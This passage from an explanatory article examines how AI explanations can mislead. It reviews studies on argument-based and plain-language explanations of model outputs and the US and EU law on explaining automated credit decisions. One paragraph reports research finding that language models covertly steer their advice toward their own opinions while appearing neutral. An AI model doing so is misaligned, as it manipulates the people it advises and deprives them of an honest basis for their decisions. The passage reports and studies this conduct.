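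Readers may also fail to notice which kind of explanation they have been given. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam problems. Some saw its reasoning text, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants said that the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text, even though the model that wrote the argument had played no part in reaching the answer. A system that offers arguments should therefore include a clear notice that they are not a record of what it did.

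### Tests of arguments without a verdict

Herrewijnen and colleagues did not test their proposals, but other researchers have tested similar ones. Many of these tests build on "evaluative AI", which Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Such a system helps users rule out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against any option they want to examine, but it need not recommend one.

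Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, compared giving people evidence without a recommendation with giving them a recommendation plus an explanation, or an explanation alone. In their experiments, evidence without a recommendation made people's decisions more accurate than the standard recommendation did and reduced their reliance on wrong AI output, but it also made them slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it was right.

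Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. He scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the true answer, counted as 1 if the individual earned more than the median and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the individual earned more and 0.64 if not. Lower averages are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

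| Help from the AI | Average score (lower = better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that could request evidence had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With only four estimates per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only 57 of the 91 people who could request evidence opened it on both sides every time. Le and colleagues had shown some evidence by default, and their task was simpler, with six facts about a house and three price ranges.

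Kornowicz's "evidence" also differed from the arguments a doctor might want. It consisted of SHAP values, sorted by whether each fact had raised or lowered the model's estimate, along with a language model's description of them. SHAP values describe what influenced the model, so they are good evidence about somebody's income only if the model has learned sensible patterns.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested arguments on a legal task. They showed 450 people a simulated social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to report illegal content under the correct provision of German law. One group had no AI help. Another saw a single provision highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Each person with AI help got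 correct help on one illegal post and faulty help on the other.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw one recommendation, and their mistakes tended to be closer to the right provision. The single recommendation led to faster decisions when it was correct. But compared with no help, it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports and sometimes made them worse. Arguments on both sides therefore seem most useful as protection against the AI's errors, though they take more time.

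Two-sided arguments can also help when people still see the AI's answer. In the study of exam problems, where half the answers were wrong, participants who saw no explanation accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Seeing only an argument in favour made people accept more answers of both kinds, 74.0% of right ones and 58.0% of wrong ones. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, so they were somewhat better at telling the two apart. A critic of persuasive explanations would expect this pattern, though the groups were small, with 25 people in each.

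A model's arguments may still be slanted when its verdict is hidden. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers made a model choose a side on a question, then asked it to help a user who was leaning one way or the other. They measured how much its advice shifted with the user's view and with the side it had chosen. The paper reports that models covertly steer their advice toward their own opinions. A doctor who receives a strong case for one diagnosis and a weak case for another has in effect received a recommendation without being told.

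The wording can have a similar effect. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) used questions from the US medical licensing exam to show that a model's framing can lead people to worse clinical decisions even when the evidence and the best decision stay the same. For example, "nine in ten patients recover" and "one in ten patients does not recover" are equally true but may lead to different choices. Developers would have to vary the wording and see whether people's decisions change, because checking each premise would not reveal the problem.

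### Tests of technical explanations in plain words

When a language model translates a technical explanation, its task is clearer because its text can be compared with the original. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, uses a language model in this way. The model only describes the importance scores that other methods have produced, and never explains the decision itself.

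The translator can still introduce errors, and plausibility is one cause of them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the direction of SHAP values they treat as "counterintuitive". Suppose a credit model has wrongly learned that a higher income makes an applicant riskier. The SHAP values would show this, but a translator might write that an applicant's high income lowered the risk, because high income usually does, and the reader would miss the model's error.

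Herrewijnen and colleagues ask for safeguards against such errors, including a step that verifies the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system with such a step. After a language model writes the text, the system extracts the text's claims about each feature's rank, value and direction of influence. It compares these with the SHAP values and sends any errors back for correction. This would catch the reversed effect of income but not an invented cause, such as the claim that age raised a patient's predicted risk because arteries stiffen, since the SHAP values contain nothing to compare it with.

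Explanations that have been translated well into words can be much easier to understand than the originals. In *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, SHAP values alone scored 0.558 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, and texts based on them scored 0.807. The texts covered the features that accounted for about 94% of the SHAP values' total size, but a text can mention a feature and still describe its effect incorrectly.

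People also feel that they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people technical charts from seven scenarios, such as credit risk and product defects, with and without a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, people's agreement that they understood how the model behind the charts works rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

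The study did not test whether participants had understood the charts correctly or whether the predictions deserved more trust. The texts also did more than translate the charts, because the researchers had instructed the model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about product defects said that the heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Participants might have trusted the prediction more after reading this even if they still could not read the chart.

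Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such texts help with actual tasks. They trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use, calculated SHAP values for 60 forecasts, and had two language models put the values into words. The same two language models then stood in for human readers and received the SHAP values either alone or with the text.

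| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes if an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five other forecasts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

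Only the last difference was statistically significant. The researchers had distorted the data by making past electricity use unusually low in cold seasons and high in warm ones. The texts described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong, and readers were half as likely to notice the problem. A text can therefore translate SHAP values faithfully and still falsely reassure readers.

In another experiment, some readers received a text about a different week. They judged the error correctly 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for readers with the right text and 45.0% for readers with none. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with the right text and 3.81 with none, though the difference between the mismatched text and no text was just short of statistical significance.

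People might respond differently from language models, and they might gain more from a text because they find SHAP values harder to read than the models do. The experiment also covered only one household and one kind of forecast. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that systems should check separately whether the input looks unlike the training data, and show any warning before the text. In the epilepsy example, the doctor would first see a notice that the model was not trained on data from this hospital's patients, and then the explanation.

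## What the law asks of explanations for automated decisions

Under Agarwal and colleagues' scheme, developers would decide how faithful an explanation must be for each use. Lenders have less freedom, because legislators in the United States and the European Union have given rejected applicants a right to an explanation. To varying degrees, the rules settle whether an explanation has to be true and whether its reader has to be able to follow it, although they do not use the terms "faithfulness" or "plausibility".

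### Credit refusals in the United States

Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, has required lenders to explain refusals. A lender must either state its reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their applications or correct mistakes.

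Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. Even if true, such a statement gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. If an application went through both scoring and an officer's review, the reasons must come from the stage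 that the applicant failed, even if the other stage considered the same factors.

Under the interpretation, a lender must also disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The bureau's example is "age of automobile". Many applicants would find "too much existing debt" more convincing, but a lender whose system relied on the car's age may not give that reason instead. On this point, US law is consistent with the view that faithfulness comes first.

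The interpretation is less strict about whether applicants can understand the reasons. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently. Most people could guess that, but they would find it harder to guess why the age of their car counted against them, since an old car might suggest a low income and a new one a large loan. The bureau also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

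### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In 2022 the bureau confirmed, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the bureau's sample notices. On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both, along with 65 other guidance documents.

The bureau said it withdrew the documents because of a general policy against issuing guidance. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a note by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), points out that the bureau did not question what the documents said and planned to consider reinstating some of them. The withdrawal did not affect the Act, the regulation or the official interpretation. A lender that uses a neural network in December 2026 must therefore still give accurate reasons, but the bureau has no current statement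 on how this duty applies to neural networks.

A rule issued in 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended this. The rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give reasons mainly deters the kind of discrimination that is still banned. A lender that relied on an applicant's sex and gave income as its reason would defeat the purpose of giving reasons.

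### How one procedure selects the reasons

The regulation does not specify how to find the principal reasons in a complicated model. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for this. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile, a set of input values that would lead to approval.

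The model's score here is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A higher score is worse for the applicant. The procedure starts from the reference profile and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch raises the score. Because the result can depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. This method is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, and is closely related to SHAP. With only two factors, the contribution of the first is

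½ × [s(first) − s(neither)] + ½ × [s(both) − s(second)]

where s(first) is the score when only the first factor has the applicant's value. The notice then names the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection amounts to a test of faithfulness. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and checks whether the score falls further when a group includes more of the factors named in the notice. If the groups are weighted in a particular way, this correlation is always strongest for the notice that B-Shap would choose.

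The procedure does not specify a reference profile. The official interpretation allows comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons, as an invented scorecard shows. More points are better, and utilisation is the share of available credit that an applicant is already using.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
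|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Utilisation | 30 | 40 | 46 |

The applicant scored 15 points lower on credit history and 10 points lower on utilisation than people who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 12 and 16 points. A lender that gave only one reason could name either factor, depending on which comparison it used, and the bureau accepts both methods.

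Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile with a favourable value for every input. An applicant compared with that profile may learn how they differ from an excellent customer, which is less useful than learning what kept them from qualifying.

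How the lender groups inputs also affects which factor comes first. Suppose three measures of credit history each add 1 to an applicant's score, utilisation adds 2, and none affects the others. Utilisation comes first if the lender lists the measures separately, but credit history comes first, with a total of 3, if the lender treats them as one factor.

### Two faithful measures that name different reasons

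A lender that has fixed the reference and the factors must still decide how to treat factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the score by 4 only if the applicant has both. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The formula above gives credit history ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 0) = 2, and utilisation the same.

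Another reasonable measure is how far the score would fall if only one factor changed to its reference value. The last column of the table adds the assumption that the applicant's score is 3.5 above the lender's limit.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in score if only this factor changes | Decision after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | Approved |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | Approved |
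| Late payments | 3 | 3 | Refused |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | Refused |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries under B-Shap, but credit history and utilisation under the other measure. Both notices describe the same model correctly. If the lender's records overstated the applicant's utilisation, correcting that entry would be enough for approval, but the B-Shap notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

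The second measure may not always be the better choice for lenders. Suppose instead that the model adds a penalty of 4 if the applicant has either late payments or a past bankruptcy, and adds 1 for recent inquiries. If an applicant has all three problems, removing either late payments or the bankruptcy leaves the penalty in place, so each scores zero on the second measure. The notice would list inquiries first, although the penalty makes up four fifths of the increase. B-Shap gives 2 each to late payments and bankruptcy, which seems more sensible. The film review that was "never boring and not bad" raised the same problem.

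The measures differ because B-Shap divides up responsibility for the applicant's score without counting any joint effect twice, while the other measure identifies the single change that would help most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation's wording does not settle which of these makes a reason "principal". The aim of helping applicants correct mistakes counts against B-Shap in the first example, but it does not provide a general rule to replace B-Shap.

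In the first example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by naming every factor. But real models often have far more factors than a notice can list, so a lender could try several defensible explanation methods and use the one whose reasons are hardest to dispute. Companies that engage in fairwashing also choose among explanations, but a lender might be able to do so without saying anything inaccurate. Requiring lenders to choose and justify a method before they see the refusals would limit this choice.

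### The Court of Justice on meaningful information

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received indicated that her credit standing was very good. An explanation that implies the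 opposite of the decision is hardly plausible, and CK had good reason to suspect that it did not describe the assessment behind her refusal.

The CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it would have to explain how it reached the actual one. The judges also required the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, even a completely accurate one.

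The judgment does not exempt companies that use complicated models. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. If a company cannot describe its model both briefly and truthfully, it will have to find a better explanation method or a simpler model.

The CJEU suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. In the lending example, the applicant could learn that lower utilisation alone would have led to approval. Such a statement is practical, but a company can still choose which of several true statements to give, as the bank did when it mentioned an applicant's income but not their demographic group. That omission should be harder to defend because the CJEU requires that people understand which of their data the system used.

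### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision, and the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even if the system did not make the decision alone, so it can cover cases that the GDPR does not, such as when a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a model's risk score.

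Article 86 does not repeat the CJEU's words "actually applied", but it is hard to see how a court could accept a false description of the system's role, since it would not explain that role. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

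Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is limited for now. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* to postpone many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. They did not amend Article 86, but they delayed the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, that rule will apply from 2 December 2027.

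They also revised a transitional rule for high-risk systems on the market before the delayed date. The Act will apply to operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the rule covers every high-risk system in use in December 2026, so few people, if any, can yet rely on Article 86. A court might interpret the rule more narrowly.

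The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Partly for this reason, a commentary published by AlgoSoc expects it to remain "in the shadow" of the GDPR.

### Truth, clarity and the right to object

The rules differ in how much they say about each requirement, but none of them requires the person to be convinced.

| Rule | Must the explanation be true? | Must the person understand it? | Must it convince them? |
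|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, it must name factors actually considered or scored | Partly: reasons must be specific, but need not say how or why they counted | No |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | Yes, it must describe what the company actually did | Yes, and it must be concise | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication | Yes, it must be "clear and meaningful" | No |

Requiring explanations to be convincing would work against the purpose of these rules. The CJEU says that people need an explanation mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who understands an explanation and objects because they find the reasons poor has used it as intended. If a persuasive but false explanation leads them to accept the decision instead, the company avoids a complaint and the person loses the chance to object.

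Unlike the neurosurgeons, applicants cannot overrule the system when an explanation looks strange. They can only try to change the decision afterwards.

If the lender gives a clear but false reason, most of the harm falls on the applicant. Suppose a notice blames high credit utilisation when the model relied on the bankruptcy of someone with the same name. The applicant may spend a year paying off credit cards and be refused again, because the false record is still in place. The lender loses little unless someone discovers the error. An offender whose judge relies on a false explanation is in a similar position, and may never see the explanation at all. Legal training does not reliably protect judges from being misled, as shown by the law students who came to trust a biased bail model.

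### How much simplification the rules allow

The main argument against requiring completely faithful explanations is that nobody could use them. A model may combine hundreds of inputs, and an applicant given all its calculations would be less able to contest a refusal than one given a few clear reasons. The CJEU accepted this argument when it rejected exhaustive descriptions, and so did the CFPB when it doubted that more than four reasons would help applicants.

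The argument justifies omitting details but not inventing them, as with the subway map. A notice that reads "late payments" can be accurate even though it omits almost everything about the model.

A notice that leaves out factors can still mislead applicants when a decision depends on many small ones. Suppose an applicant's score is 2 above the limit, and the four largest of 40 independent factors add 0.3 each. A notice naming those four would be accurate and easy to read, but an applicant who corrected all of them would lower the score by only 1.2 and still be refused. Lenders could easily tell applicants that the four reasons explain only part of the result, although the official interpretation does not require this.

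Applicants usually cannot tell whether a notice is true, even if they can judge whether it is clear. The Austrian court in CK's case feared that without a way to check, companies could give incorrect information and the right would be worthless. Its expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation against other cases.

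The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. When a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the formula herself, but an authority or court could compare it with what the agency had told her. The CJEU also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.
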